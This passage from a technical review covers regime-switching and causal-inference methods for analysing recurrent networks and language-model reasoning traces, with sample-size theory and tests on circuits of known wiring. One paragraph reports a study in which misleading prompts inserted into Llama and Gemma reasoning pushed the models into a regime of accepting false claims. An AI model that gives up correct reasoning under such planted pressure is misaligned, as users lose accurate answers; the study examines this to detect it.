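In the standard model, the next regime depends only on the current one. If a regime should start whenever the activations enter a particular region, the model cannot learn this rule. Linderman and colleagues' recurrent version adds it by letting the state influence the switch. With two regimes, the probability of the first is

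$$P(k_{t+1} = 1) = \sigma(R_{k_t}\,x_t + r_{k_t}) ,$$

where $x_t$ is the current state and the weights $R$ and offsets $r$ come from the data. With more regimes, the model makes a series of such choices: regime 1 or not, then regime 2 or not, and so on.

An LSTM or GRU computes its gates with the same kind of formula, plus an input term that the recurrent model can also include. But a gate scales a signal by the sigmoid's value, while the switching model uses that value as the probability of choosing one regime over another. The two are nearly equivalent when the gate is almost always close to 0 or 1. The fitted weights $R$ also indicate which units trigger a switch, and so which units may be modulators.

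The recurrent version is also better suited to how long regimes last. In the standard model, the chance of leaving a regime is the same at every step, however long the regime has lasted. That poorly describes the LSTM cell that stores a plural subject, because the cell keeps it until the verb arrives.

Linderman and colleagues simulated a point moving around an oval track under four regimes for 10,000 steps. Both the standard and recurrent versions could identify the regimes from the simulated data. But in new data generated from the fitted models, only the recurrent version produced regular laps, because the standard version switched regimes regardless of where the point was. The recurrent version is harder to estimate because making switching depend on the state breaks the Gaussian formulas that keep the standard calculations easy. Linderman and colleagues restored those formulas with auxiliary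 random variables and drew samples of the parameters instead of using EM.

### Regimes in reasoning traces

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, applied a switching model to written reasoning. They recorded the final-layer activations of eight language models at the end of every sentence, which gave about 9,800 traces and 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions. A single linear model had an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of about 0.51, and the distribution of its residuals had several peaks. They projected the activations onto 40 directions, which kept about half of the variance, and fitted a four-regime model with EM. This model had an $R^2$ of about 0.68 on held-out traces.

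Only the second model used the projection, so the difference between the two scores may not come only from the number of regimes. In another comparison, which used the same 40 directions for both models, the score rose from 0.58 with one regime to 0.74 with four. The paper does not explain why the four-regime model scores 0.68 in one place and 0.74 in another, but the gain is about 0.16 either way.

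The peaks in the residuals are weaker evidence. Carson and Reisizadeh had removed all small transitions, and cutting the middle out of a bell curve leaves two peaks, though this effect weakens as the number of dimensions grows. Some peaks may also reflect differences between the eight language models. A switching model fitted to Llama-2-70B's answers to math problems had an $R^2$ of 0.73 on that task and 0.65 on Llama's answers to a different kind of question, but only 0.48 on Mistral-7B's answers to the math problems.

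Carson and Reisizadeh present a case study in which the cause of the switch was known. They inserted misleading prompts into chains of reasoning by Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B and fitted a switching model with three regimes: rejecting a false claim, wavering and accepting it. The prompts sharply raised the estimated probability of moving into the accepting regime. The switching model was 88% accurate at predicting whether Llama would end up accepting the claim, compared with 68% for a GRU trained for the same purpose.

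In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared four base models with versions trained further on reasoning. They also used one activation vector per sentence, from a single layer at a time, but compressed it with a nonlinear encoder trained to place neighboring sentences close together. The switching model beat a single linear autoregression in all twelve cases they list in detail, which cover three pairs of models on two math benchmarks. The gains in $R^2$ were modest, from 0.035 to 0.116. In every pair, the gain was larger for the base model than for the reasoning model.

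The main claim is that reasoning training produces richer regimes. The most consistent evidence is a measure of how far the transition probabilities are from being equal, which rose in all four pairs. But with $K$ regimes, if every move to a different regime has a probability below $1/K$, this measure equals the probability of staying in the same regime minus $1/K$. Applying that formula to each model's averages, with the effective number of regimes as $K$, reproduces all eight values to within 0.02. The measure therefore adds little to the effective number of regimes and the probability of staying, which changed less consistently. The effective number of regimes roughly doubled in two pairs and barely changed in the other two. The probability of staying rose clearly in two pairs and hardly changed in the others.

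Persistence did rise clearly from base to reasoning versions in a more controlled comparison, which used five regimes for every model and only math problems that both versions had solved. Differences in accuracy or in the number of regimes therefore cannot explain the rise. The average regime lasted 2.2 sentences in the smallest base model and 4.7 in its reasoning version. In the 14-billion-parameter pair, it lasted 2.9 sentences in the base model and 8.7 in the reasoning version.

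### Labels chosen with hindsight

EM computes regime probabilities from the whole recording, including the value the model is supposed to predict. Harrasse and colleagues decode their regimes this way. Carson and Reisizadeh give a prediction formula that uses only activations up to the present, but they also mention forward-backward inference, which normally uses later activations too. If it used them here, their switching model had an unfair advantage over the GRU in predicting the next activations. On Llama, the switching model scored 0.72 and the GRU scored 0.48.

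Choosing regime labels in hindsight can make a model seem to predict a series that is unpredictable. For example, if an analyst labels each step of pure Gaussian noise with variance 1 by its sign, then predicting 0.8 for the positive steps and −0.8 for the negative ones explains 64% of the variance. EM is less prone to this error than a method that gives each step its best-fitting label, because one Gaussian already describes the noise and a second adds nothing to the likelihood in the long run. Still, a fair comparison should predict each step with regime probabilities computed only from earlier steps. Holding out some traces does not help if the analyst uses later sentences from those traces to choose the labels.

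### Regimes or pieces of a curve?

Even a fair gain in prediction does not show that a network has separate regimes. Suppose $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and $y = x^2$, so the effect of $x$ on $y$ is a fixed curve with no regimes and no modulator. One straight line explains none of the variance in $y$, but two lines, one for negative and one for positive $x$, explain 94%, and four explain 99.6%.

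Linderman and colleagues give a more realistic example, the Lorenz attractor. This chaotic system has smooth equations that contain products of variables, and its path loops around one center for a while and then around another. Their model fitted it well with two regimes, each a linear rotation, although influence in the system changes continuously with the state.

In one of several controls, Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted coefficients but shuffled which regime's coefficients applied at which steps. Prediction became much worse in every model and benchmark, particularly in later layers. This rules out interchangeable regimes, but lines fitted to pieces of a curve would also pass this test. In the example with $y = x^2$, swapping the two lines lowers $R^2$ from 0.94 to about −14.

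In another control, they shuffled the sentences before fitting. The switching model then did worse than the single linear model in every case, by 0.05 to 0.44 in $R^2$. Order therefore matters, but it would in any process where one step depends on the last, with or without regimes. The size of the loss is also hard to interpret. A switching model can always match a single linear model by giving all its regimes the same coefficients, so part of the loss must come from the fitting procedure.

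They also checked whether their encoder had created the persistence by pulling neighboring sentences together. When they trained it on pairs of non-adjacent sentences instead, the reasoning models still had more persistent regimes than the base models in all twelve settings. This is good evidence that the difference comes from the activations. But a state that moves slowly along a curve will also stay on one piece for many steps.

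Comparing the regimes with information not used to fit the model is more useful. Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence by its role in the reasoning. In the smallest reasoning model, a single regime contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. The regimes therefore correspond to recognizable activities, though the boundaries between those activities may be gradual.

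The researchers also steered base models toward the transitions of their reasoning versions, on problems that the base models had failed in all eight attempts. The steered models solved 22 to 60% of these problems within eight attempts. The baseline is zero only because of how the problems were selected, so eight new attempts without steering might have solved some too. A comparison with steering in random directions would also be useful.

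The controls suggest that one set of coefficients is not enough for these traces, but they don't show whether the coefficients switch between a few distinct settings or change continuously. In a recurrent network, an analyst could find out which by computing the Jacobian at many steps. If there were real regimes, its entries would form a few tight groups, whereas in the curve example the derivative takes every value between −2 and 2. This test is harder to apply to sentence-level traces, because one sentence influences the next partly through the model's choice of words, which is not a smooth operation.

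### Regimes taken from the network's own Jacobian

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, use the Jacobian to define the regimes. They start from fixed points, states that the network's update leaves unchanged for a given input $x^*$. Near a fixed point $h^*$, the network behaves approximately like a linear system whose coefficients are the Jacobian at $h^*$. Their model moves from one such approximation to the next:

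$$a_t = h^*_t + J(h^*_t)\,(a_{t-1} - h^*_t) + J^{\text{inp}}(h^*_t)\,(x_t - x^*), \qquad h^*_t = E(a_{t-1}) .$$

Here $a_t$ is the switching model's state, $J$ and $J^{\text{inp}}$ are the derivatives of the original network's update with respect to the state and the input, and $E$ is a small second network that outputs a fixed point $h^*_t$ for the current state. The coefficients come from the original network's weights, so adding regimes adds no parameters, and the regimes can form a continuum. Smith and colleagues train both networks together, with penalties that keep $h^*_t$ close to a true fixed point and $a_t$ close to the original network's state.

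On a task that required a GRU to remember three binary values, the model used eight fixed points, one for each combination of values. On a version of the color and motion task described earlier, it used two continuous lines of fixed points, one per context. When trained on recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements, it used the same linear system at every step of every trial. The model can therefore use a single regime when one is enough, without anyone choosing $K$.

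However, training the two together can change the network under study. A GRU trained normally on the memory task had stable fixed points for the eight combinations and unstable ones between them. With joint training, all the fixed points became marginally stable, even when training started from the normal GRU's trained weights. On the color and motion task, joint training hardly changed the solution. An analyst who wants to explain an existing network therefore has to check that the jointly trained one still works the same way.

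### Causal graphs that change

Another group of methods estimates a causal graph for each regime, showing which units directly influence which others. According to *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (Zan, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), Regime-PCMCI learns the regimes and their graphs from the data but considers only lagged links. This is a problem when the recorded units include an LSTM's gates, because the gates act on the cell within the same time step.

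Balsells Rodas and colleagues developed a neural model that also uses only lagged links. It gives each variable its own state, so ten units with two states each need two sets of outgoing links per unit instead of a complete graph for each of the 1,024 joint settings. In a linear simulation with hidden states, it classified 92% of links correctly and identified the state in 99% of cases. The task was fairly easy, since each state depended only on whether the variable was negative. In the simulation of balls and springs, accuracy fell from 99.7% with one state to 74.9% with eight, even though the model was given the states.

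Zan and colleagues' own method allows links within a step. It starts by assigning steps to regimes at random, then alternates between estimating a graph for each regime and moving each step to the regime that predicts it best. Earlier methods predict a variable from its estimated causes, so an error in the graph can send steps to the wrong regime. This method uses the variable's Markov blanket, which consists of its causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. Given the blanket, no other recorded variable improves the prediction. Zan and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier ones on simulated data and on records from monitored computer systems.

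Assigning each step to its best-fitting regime can lead to the hindsight error described above. The method reduces this risk by limiting the number of switches, so it cannot model gates that change at every token. It also needs at least $(2\tau+1)d$ steps in each regime, where $d$ is the number of variables and $\tau$ is the longest lag. For 100 units and a longest lag of one step, the minimum is 300 steps per regime.

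The theory's assumptions only partly fit gated networks. It requires the regimes to have different graphs, so it does not cover an influence that changes from $+1$ to $-1$, or from strong to weak, without disappearing. It also requires the regime to be the only hidden common cause, but an unrecorded input to a network can drive many units within a single regime.

### When the data determine the regimes

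Harrasse and colleagues show that if a recording comes from a switching autoregression with Gaussian noise, unlimited data determine the coefficients, noise variances and transition probabilities, but not the numbering of the regimes. Their main conditions are that the analyst knows the number of regimes, every transition is possible, noise affects every direction of the state, and different regimes give different predictions from almost every state.

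The argument first fixes the current state. The next value then follows a mixture of $K$ Gaussians, one for each regime, and the components can be uniquely recovered from the mixture. For example, if the coefficients are $+1$ and $-1$ and the source is 2, the components are centered at 2 and −2. Repeating this for other source values traces out two lines, one for each regime. The lines cross at zero, but each regime must be linear, so they can continue past the crossing in only one way. The joint distribution of three successive values then gives the transition probabilities.

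If the analyst chooses too many regimes, the data no longer determine how long each regime lasts. A regime that persists with probability 0.9 can be split into two copies with the same coefficients, each equally likely to be active at every step while the regime lasts. Each copy then persists with probability 0.45, but the model's predictions are unchanged. Comparing persistence between two networks can therefore give a wrong result if the model of one network has too many regimes.

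These results do not apply when the regimes are pieces of a continuous change, because no true number of regimes exists. One way to check for this is to record more data of the same kind and choose $K$ again with BIC. The chosen $K$ should level off if the network has a few real regimes and the linear form is right within each, but it should keep growing if the regimes are pieces of a curve, because with more data BIC can select ever smaller pieces.

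## How much data the richer models need

Every alternative to the pooled fit has more coefficients, so it needs a longer recording. With 100 units and five lags, a VAR has $100 \times 5 = 500$ coefficients for each target unit, and a switching model with four regimes has 2,000. If each of the 500 coefficients may vary with the latest value of any unit, the regression has $500 \times 100 = 50{,}000$ products, about 5,000 of which are duplicates because swapping source and modulator gives the same product. A full second-order Volterra model has 500 linear terms plus $500 \times 501/2 = 125{,}250$ squares and products.

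All targets share the same predictors, so the same recording can be used to fit every target, and the length it needs depends on the number of coefficients per target. With $q$ coefficients per target, $n$ recorded steps and Gaussian predictors, the variance of a least-squares fit's prediction error on new data exceeds the noise variance by a fraction of about $q/(n-q-1)$. Keeping this excess to 10% takes about $11q$ steps.

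| Model | Coefficients per target | Steps for a 10% excess |
|---|---|---|
| VAR | 500 | 5,500 |
| Four equally common, labeled regimes | 2,000 | 22,000 |
| Any unit may modulate any source | 50,000 | 550,000 |
| Full second-order Volterra | 125,750 | 1.4 million |

With a language model, recording enough data to reach even the last figure takes only an afternoon. But with 1,000 units, the Volterra model has 12.5 million terms and needs almost 140 million steps of data. Storing the covariance matrix of its predictors would take more than a petabyte.

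### What the theorems guarantee

The rule of 11 steps per coefficient assumes that any coefficient might matter. If most are zero, an analyst can use the lasso, which penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. Basu and Michailidis (2015), in *Regularized estimation in sparse high-dimensional time series models*, proved that for a VAR with $N$ units and $p$ lags, the total squared error of the coefficients is at most a constant times

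$$\frac{k\,(2\ln N + \ln p)}{n},$$

where $k$ is the number of nonzero coefficients in the whole system. If each of 100 units has ten sources, each acting at one of five lags, then $k = 1{,}000$ and the numerator is about 10,800. The corresponding figure for ordinary least squares is 50,000, the number of all coefficients. The constants differ, so this comparison is rough.

When each target is fitted separately, the number of candidate terms also matters only through its logarithm, which is 6.2 for the VAR's 500 terms and 11.7 for the Volterra model's 125,750. Finding a few gated influences among all possible products would take only about twice as much data per true term. But the theorem assumes a stable, stationary Gaussian process with constant coefficients, and products of Gaussian variables are not Gaussian. Basu and Michailidis leave nonlinear processes to future work.

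They also simulated 30 units with one lag and 120 steps. The error of ordinary least squares was 1.65 to 4.94 times as large as the coefficients, which is worse than setting every coefficient to zero. The lasso's error was still 0.68 to 0.98 times as large as the coefficients, but it ranked true links above absent ones with a score of 0.63 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. That may be enough to choose which links to test by intervention.

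The amount of data a switching model needs depends on how often the rarest regime occurs. In *Identification and Adaptive Control of Markov Jump Systems*, Sattar, Du and colleagues (2021) assumed that the analyst observes every regime label, that the noise is Gaussian, that the system keeps returning to every regime, and that the average squared activity converges. Their bound on the recording length grows as $1/\pi_{\min}^2$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the rarest regime's share of the steps, though they consider only a factor of $1/\pi_{\min}$ unavoidable.

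In *Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory*, Wang and Tyagi (2026) reach that smaller factor under different assumptions. The regime is again known, but it is drawn at random, independently at each step, and in the linear case every regime's matrix must shrink the state. The squared error of each coefficient in regime $i$ is then of order $S/(\pi_i n)$, where $\pi_i n$ is the expected number of steps spent in that regime and $S$ measures how strongly the steps depend on one another.

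There is a similar theory for product terms. Sattar, Oymak and Ozay (2022), in *Finite Sample Identification of Bilinear Dynamical Systems*, studied $N$ units whose coefficients vary linearly with $m$ modulators and found an error of order $\sqrt{N(m+1)/n}$. Since $N(m+1)$ is the number of coefficients per target at one lag, the data needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of coefficients. But the theorem assumes that the modulators are external inputs with independent Gaussian values at every step, whereas a network's gates depend on its units.

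Halving the error ordinarily takes four times as many steps. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (Yi, Lu and Yu, 2026) shows that about twice as many are enough when the noise has a known bound and often comes close to it. The method rejects every set of coefficients that would require noise beyond the bound. However, the recording length needed for the guarantee grows as $N^{3.5}m^5$, which is $10^{12}$ for 100 units and ten modulators, ignoring constant factors. The method may work with far less data, but the theorem gives no practical guarantee at that size.

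An analyst without regime labels has to recover them as well. In *Learning Mixtures of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Chen and Poor (2022) start from many short recordings, each from one of $K$ unknown linear systems. Their algorithm groups recordings with similar covariances, fits a rough model to each group, assigns further recordings to the best-fitting model and then refits. If the systems are about equally common, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $KN/\varepsilon^2$ steps in total, $K$ times as many as for one system. Labeled recordings would also need about $K$ times as many, so missing labels add little to the data needed for the final estimates.

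Chen and Poor separated four systems of 80 units using recordings of 5 to 20 steps, so a recording can have fewer steps than the system has units. Their guarantee requires Gaussian noise, stable systems that differ clearly from one another, and no change of regime within a short recording, so it does not cover gates that change at every token. The four-regime model of reasoning traces had plenty of data by these standards, with 40,000 transitions for 160 coefficients per target, but its regimes could change at every sentence.

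All of these theorems also assume noise that pushes the state in every direction. In a trained network, only the input varies, and it may barely move the state in some directions.

### A regime that occurs in 1% of steps

Suppose a gate is shut in 1% of steps, the analyst knows which ones, and a five-lag VAR has 500 coefficients for each target. In 100,000 recorded steps, the gate is shut about 1,000 times, which gives two steps per coefficient. The error variance on new shut-gate steps is then twice the noise variance. Reducing it to 10% above the noise variance takes about 5,500 shut-gate steps, or 550,000 steps overall. If the architecture rules out all but ten of the 500 coefficients, 111 shut-gate steps are enough, or about 11,000 steps overall.

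The length of each visit to the regime matters too. If every visit lasts one step, a recording of 10,000 steps contains about 100 visits. If visits last 100 steps on average, the recording contains one visit on average, and more than a third of such recordings contain none. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) measures the effective sample size by the number of nearly independent blocks, which depends on the transition matrix. When visits average 100 steps, the correlation between regime labels takes about 450 steps to fall to 1%, so 10,000 steps contain only about 22 such blocks.

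Long visits to a regime do help an analyst who has no labels, as in the earlier switching example with coefficients of $+1$ and $-1$. They help even more when one regime is rare. If it accounts for 1% of steps, the log odds that a given step belongs to it start at $\ln(1/99) \approx -4.6$. With source and noise variances of 1, a step from that regime raises the log odds by 2 on average, which is usually too little to identify it, but ten such steps in a row raise them by 20 on average.

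### Correlated tokens

Successive tokens repeat some of the same information. If a series has a correlation of $\rho$ between successive steps, and this correlation fades geometrically, then for estimating its mean $n$ steps are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. According to *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025), 2,000 effective samples take 3,000 steps at $\rho = 0.2$ but 18,000 at $\rho = 0.8$. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) plotted prediction error against $n_{\text{eff}}$ instead of $n$, and the learning curves for different correlations merged into one. In language models, Cagnetta and Acevedo found that correlations fade more slowly in deeper layers, so the same text provides fewer effective samples there.

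This discount does not automatically apply to regression coefficients. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (2024) proves that when the fit minimizes squared error, the main part of the error need not depend directly on how slowly the data's dependence on past values fades. For a single unit that follows $y_t = \rho\,y_{t-1} + e_t$, the estimate of $\rho$ has variance $(1-\rho^2)/n$, so stronger correlation between successive values makes the estimate more accurate.

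The discount applies again when the model's errors also correlate over time, as they can when the model omits a slowly changing input. If a source and the errors are unrelated to each other but each has a correlation of 0.8 between successive steps, the variance of the estimated coefficient is about 4.6 times what it would be with independent steps.

### Why conditional transfer entropy degrades

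Conditioning on another variable adds one coefficient per lag to a linear regression. But a general estimate of transfer entropy has to compare steps at which all the conditioning variables have similar values, and such steps soon become scarce as variables are added. With $c$ binary conditioning variables, there are $2^c$ combinations of values. A recording of 10,000 steps has about 300 steps per combination with five variables, and about 10 with ten. With 20 variables, about 99% of steps have a combination that occurs nowhere else in the recording.

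The estimate can be too high or too low. If a binary source and target are unrelated, the simplest estimate is still positive by about $2^c/(2n)$ nats on average, because small samples usually show some relation by chance. In the same recording, this bias is 0.0016 nats with five conditioning variables and 0.05 with ten. With 20, the estimate falls almost to zero. Nearly every combination occurs only once, so the conditioning variables appear to determine the target on their own and the source appears to add nothing, even if it provides a full bit.

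Methods that assume smooth relationships instead of using bins also improve more slowly with data as the number of variables grows. Wang and Tyagi's bound for smooth nonlinear functions shows the same difficulty, though they did not study transfer entropy. For functions that are roughly twice differentiable, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data with two units and 3.4 times as much with three. For a linear model, it takes twice as much data regardless of the number of units.

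Conditioning can also hide the influence the analyst is looking for. In a deterministic network, a source has no variation left once the analyst conditions on everything that determines it. Its true conditional transfer entropy to the target is then zero, even if changing the source would change the target.

### Can more runs solve the problem?

An analyst can reduce sampling noise by running the trained network as often as they like. The 550,000 steps in the 1% example are only 550 texts of 1,000 tokens.

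But more runs of the same kind can add little information. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) considers many samples drawn from a language model. If every pair of draws has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ draws give as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones, which never exceeds $1/\rho$. Suppose an analyst wants an average over ordinary text but uses one sentence template, and the runs correlate at 0.1. A thousand runs then give about as much information as ten independent ones.

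Gaps in the support are a more basic obstacle. If two candidate modulators have a correlation of $r$, separating their coefficients takes $1/(1-r^2)$ times as much data as if they were uncorrelated. At $r = 0.99$ that is 50 times as much, which may be feasible for a linear regression, although G-NAVAR never recovered the modulators at that correlation. At $r = 1$, no amount of data can separate them. Control engineers call the condition that fails here persistent excitation. In the version Yi and colleagues use, the predictors, including the products, must vary by some minimum amount in every direction within every window of a fixed length.

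An analyst can fill some gaps in the data by choosing the inputs. If the gate shuts after "not", the analyst can write texts in which it is shut half the time, which reduces the 550,000 steps needed to about 11,000. Chosen texts can also separate units that normally vary together. For example, if one unit responds to legal topics and another to formal language, informal texts about law will separate them. Chosen texts change the pooled average, so the analyst should use them to fit each context separately.

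Separating a gate from the signals that determine it, which no choice of text can do, requires adding the noise described earlier to the gate after the network computes it and before the network uses it. Adding independent noise to many units in the same run also provides the variation in every direction that the theorems assume.

The injected noise has to be large enough for its effect to be measurable. If the rest of the target's variation has standard deviation 1, estimating an influence to within about 0.05 takes 1,600 steps with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 40,000 with 0.1. Estimating how one signal modulates another from injected noise alone takes more steps, because the estimate relies on the product of two small perturbations. The same accuracy then requires 6,400 steps with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 4 million with 0.1.

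Large noise, however, can push a network into states that it never reaches in normal use. In the bilinear systems that Sattar and colleagues studied, stronger random inputs improve the estimates only while the system stays stable. For a single unit with coefficient $0.8 + 0.5\,u_t$, where $u_t$ is the random input, the average squared activity grows without bound once the standard deviation of $u_t$ exceeds 1.2. Saturation may prevent such growth in a trained network, but the measurements could still describe unusual states.

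### The cost of computing Jacobians instead

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. The Jacobian sample described earlier, with 100 targets in 200 contexts, therefore takes about as much computation as 40,000 forward passes. If the texts are equally long, that is more than 70 times the computation needed to record the 550 texts in the 1% example. For a single target, the 200 contexts take the equivalent of 600 forward passes, about the same as the recording.

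When the analyst already knows where the rare regime occurs, ten examples of it may be enough for a first look. Computing the derivatives for all 100 targets then takes about as much compute as 2,000 forward passes, or four times as much as the recording. The derivatives are exact at those ten steps and do not require a regression, a choice of lags or rich support. In a transformer, each backward pass also covers all earlier positions, but it gives total effects, including those that pass through other recorded units.

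Intervening on one unit at a time also involves no sampling noise. For 100 sources in one context, it takes 101 forward passes, including the original run, and shows the effects on every target. This takes about half as much compute as 100 backward passes.

Derivatives take the least computation in an LSTM. Its cell-state Jacobian is a sum of three weight matrices, each with its rows rescaled, so computing every entry takes about as much work as one ordinary update.

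## Tests on networks whose wiring is known

Derivatives can replace inference from recordings, and they also let an analyst test it by recording a known network, applying an inference method, and comparing the result with what the network actually does. Researchers have run such tests for years, mostly on simulated circuits, and have nearly always used one fixed wiring diagram as the correct answer.

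### Why the weights are not the correct answer

In an LSTM, a large weight $U^g_{ab}$ means that hidden unit $b$ can change the candidate for cell $a$. If the cell's input gate is shut in 95% of steps, the weight has no direct effect on the cell in those steps. A method that reports no link for those steps is right, but a test based on weights would count this as an error.

A better reference is the Jacobian entry $J_{ij,t}$ at each step $t$ of the recording. For a lag of $k$ steps, it is the derivative of the target at step $t$ with respect to the source at step $t-k$, with all other recorded past values held fixed. This corresponds to what a VAR coefficient is meant to measure. Where derivatives are uninformative, as with saturated or binary units, the experimenter can replace the source's value with one from another step and measure how much the target changes.

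The score then has to reward a method for getting the right link at the right time. One option is

$$S_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (\hat J_{ij,t} - J_{ij,t})^2}{\sum_t (J_{ij,t} - \bar J_{ij})^2},$$

where $\hat J_{ij,t}$ is the method's estimate at step $t$ and $\bar J_{ij}$ is the true average. A perfect method scores 1, and the best possible constant scores 0. Take the earlier gate that is open in 20% of steps and has a louder source while open. The pooled coefficient is 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25 at every step. The true influence has a variance of 0.16, which gives a score of $1 - 0.25/0.16 \approx -0.56$. The pooled fit does worse than the plain average would. (Links with constant influence need an ordinary error measure, because the denominator is zero.)

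Measures such as transfer entropy have no coefficients to compare, but they can be scored by how often they give a link a higher value at a step where it is active than at a step where it is not. A method that gives each link the same value at every step scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

### A decision network with different links on correct and error trials

Asadpour and Wong-Lin (2024), in *Can multivariate Granger causality detect directed connectivity...*, came closest to testing Granger causality on influences that change. Their network models a choice between left and right, with two competing sensorimotor units, one for each option. When one reaches a threshold, an inhibitory unit and an uncertainty unit become active briefly, and then two motor units compete to carry out the choice. The wiring is fixed, but different parts of it matter in different phases.

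They simulated 2,000 trials at each level of evidence, from 0% (no difference between the inputs) to 100%, and added 10,000 trials at four of the lower levels. They sorted the trials into correct and error choices and aligned them to either the start of the stimulus or the decision. Then they fitted VARs in sliding windows of 75 ms and of 100 to 400 ms. Windows shorter than 75 ms contained too little variation to fit the model.

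The analysis worked best on the hardest trials, with evidence below 4%, and in windows of 100 ms. Between 420 and 520 ms after the stimulus began, it found links between the inhibitory and uncertainty units, with a Granger causality below 0.5 on correct trials and about 1.9 on error trials. It also found links from each of these units to both sensorimotor units. It did not find these links with stronger evidence or longer windows.

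The method found more of the circuit around the time of the decision. The graphs for correct and error trials shared a core that included links from the inhibitory and uncertainty units to both motor units. Correct trials also showed links from the right sensorimotor unit to its left counterpart and to the right motor unit, while error trials also showed a link from the inhibitory unit to the left sensorimotor unit. Combining all the graphs recovered most of the original wiring. Some links were missing, which Asadpour and Wong-Lin attribute to low activity, and some were spurious, mostly because an indirect route looked like a direct one.

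This is encouraging for an analyst who fits contexts separately, but the model's symmetry is a reason for caution. Its left and right halves are alike, and "correct" meant "right" in these simulations. With almost no evidence for either side, the error graph should therefore be close to a mirror image of the correct one. The link strengths before the decision fit this, since the stronger links ran to the sensorimotor unit for the rejected option in both cases. The graphs around the decision don't fit it, because both contain a link from the uncertainty unit to the left sensorimotor unit and neither contains the matching link to the right one. Some of the difference between these graphs is probably unrelated to the choice.

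Sorting trials by outcome can also create false links. The choice depends on both sensorimotor units, so selecting trials by choice can make the units appear related, just as selecting steps by a gate's value can. Combining graphs makes false links more likely. If each of four graphs independently included an absent link 5% of the time, the combined graph would include it 19% of the time. The study doesn't report a fit to correct and error trials together, so it is unclear how much separating them helped.

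### False links with unlimited data

Errors like these can occur without short windows or unrecorded units. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, gave inference methods unlimited data from every cell in a simulated circuit. Even sophisticated methods tended to infer connections between neurons that were unconnected but highly correlated.

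The neurons formed a ring in which each had the same pattern of weights to its neighbors, and a single number scaled all the weights. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits...* (2020), the network acted as a sensory circuit when the weights were weak, amplified its input when they were moderate, and acted as a memory when they were strong. The false connections appeared when the weights were strong, although the wiring layout stayed the same.

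Das and Fiete trace the errors to a mismatch between the network's real dynamics and the model used for inference. When two neurons correlate because they share a recorded input, a correct model fully accounts for the correlation through that input, but a model of the wrong form does so only partly.

Suppose $z$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 that drives two other units through the same curve, $x$ after one step and $y$ after two:

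$$x_t = z_{t-1}^3 + \text{noise}, \qquad y_t = z_{t-2}^3 + \text{noise}.$$

A linear model with two lags predicts $y_t$ from $z_{t-2}$ and $x_{t-1}$, among other values. The best linear approximation to $z^3$ is $3z$, which leaves a remainder with variance $15 - 9 = 6$. Since $x_{t-1}$ contains the same remainder, it gets a positive coefficient. With noise of variance 6 in $x$, the coefficient is $6/(6+6) = 0.5$, although $x$ has no effect on $y$ and the recording includes all three units.

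No gate is involved here, so a false link does not show that influence depends on context. But the model also has the wrong form when a gate is present, as in the earlier pooled fit, which gave a coefficient of 0.24 to a source that never acted.

Das and Fiete suggest using a simple suppressing input to push the circuit far from its usual activity, then running the inference on the resulting data. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) specifies sampling shortly after the push and notes that the experimenter does not need to control each neuron separately. Pushing a trained network this way is easy because one can overwrite its hidden state. In a gated network, though, the push would also move the gates, so the estimates might describe contexts that ordinary inputs never produce.

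### Evolved circuits made of logic gates

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, tested transfer entropy on networks produced by simulated evolution, each with 16 binary neurons connected by two-input logic gates. Of 100 populations per task, 98 produced a circuit that detected motion perfectly, and 71 produced one that perfectly located the source of a sound.

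Logic gates are a binary version of the gates in an LSTM. An AND gate passes on one input when the other is 1 and blocks it when the other is 0. An XOR gate flips one input when the other is 1 and passes it on unchanged when the other is 0, so the second input acts like the sign in the random-sign example. When the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, transfer entropy from each input is 0.31 bits for AND and, as in the random-sign example, zero for XOR.

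Tehrani-Saleh and Adami defined the true links by working out each neuron's next value as a function of all the others and excluding any connected neuron that made no difference. The result still has only one entry per pair of neurons, so an AND gate's input appears as an influence even in steps when the other input is 0 and flipping the first would change nothing.

The conditions were unusually good for transfer entropy. The recordings covered every neuron and every possible sensory input, without noise, and every effect took exactly one step. Counting any value above zero as a link gave these results:

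| Task | Hits per circuit | False alarms per circuit | Share of true links found | Share of absent links reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion detection | 13.1 | 15.2 | 69.8% | 6.4% |
| Sound localization | 21.5 | 34.4 | 80.9% | 15.0% |

The false-alarm rates look low because most pairs of neurons have no link. Fewer than half of the links inferred from transfer entropy were real (46% in motion detection and 38% in sound localization). Some ran backward, which Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute to accidental correlations in periodic signals. Their measure conditioned only on the target's own past, so common inputs probably caused other false alarms. The test therefore provides little evidence about conditional transfer entropy.

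It is harder to explain why transfer entropy found a larger share of the links in sound localization. By the calculation for balanced inputs, it should have missed more per essential gate in sound localization (0.34 bits) than in motion detection (0.25 bits). The likely reason is that inputs in a working circuit are seldom balanced or independent, so even with an XOR gate, the transfer entropy from a single input is above zero. If so, complete cancellation may be rarer in trained networks than the random-sign example suggests, but this needs testing.

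### The simulated zebrafish

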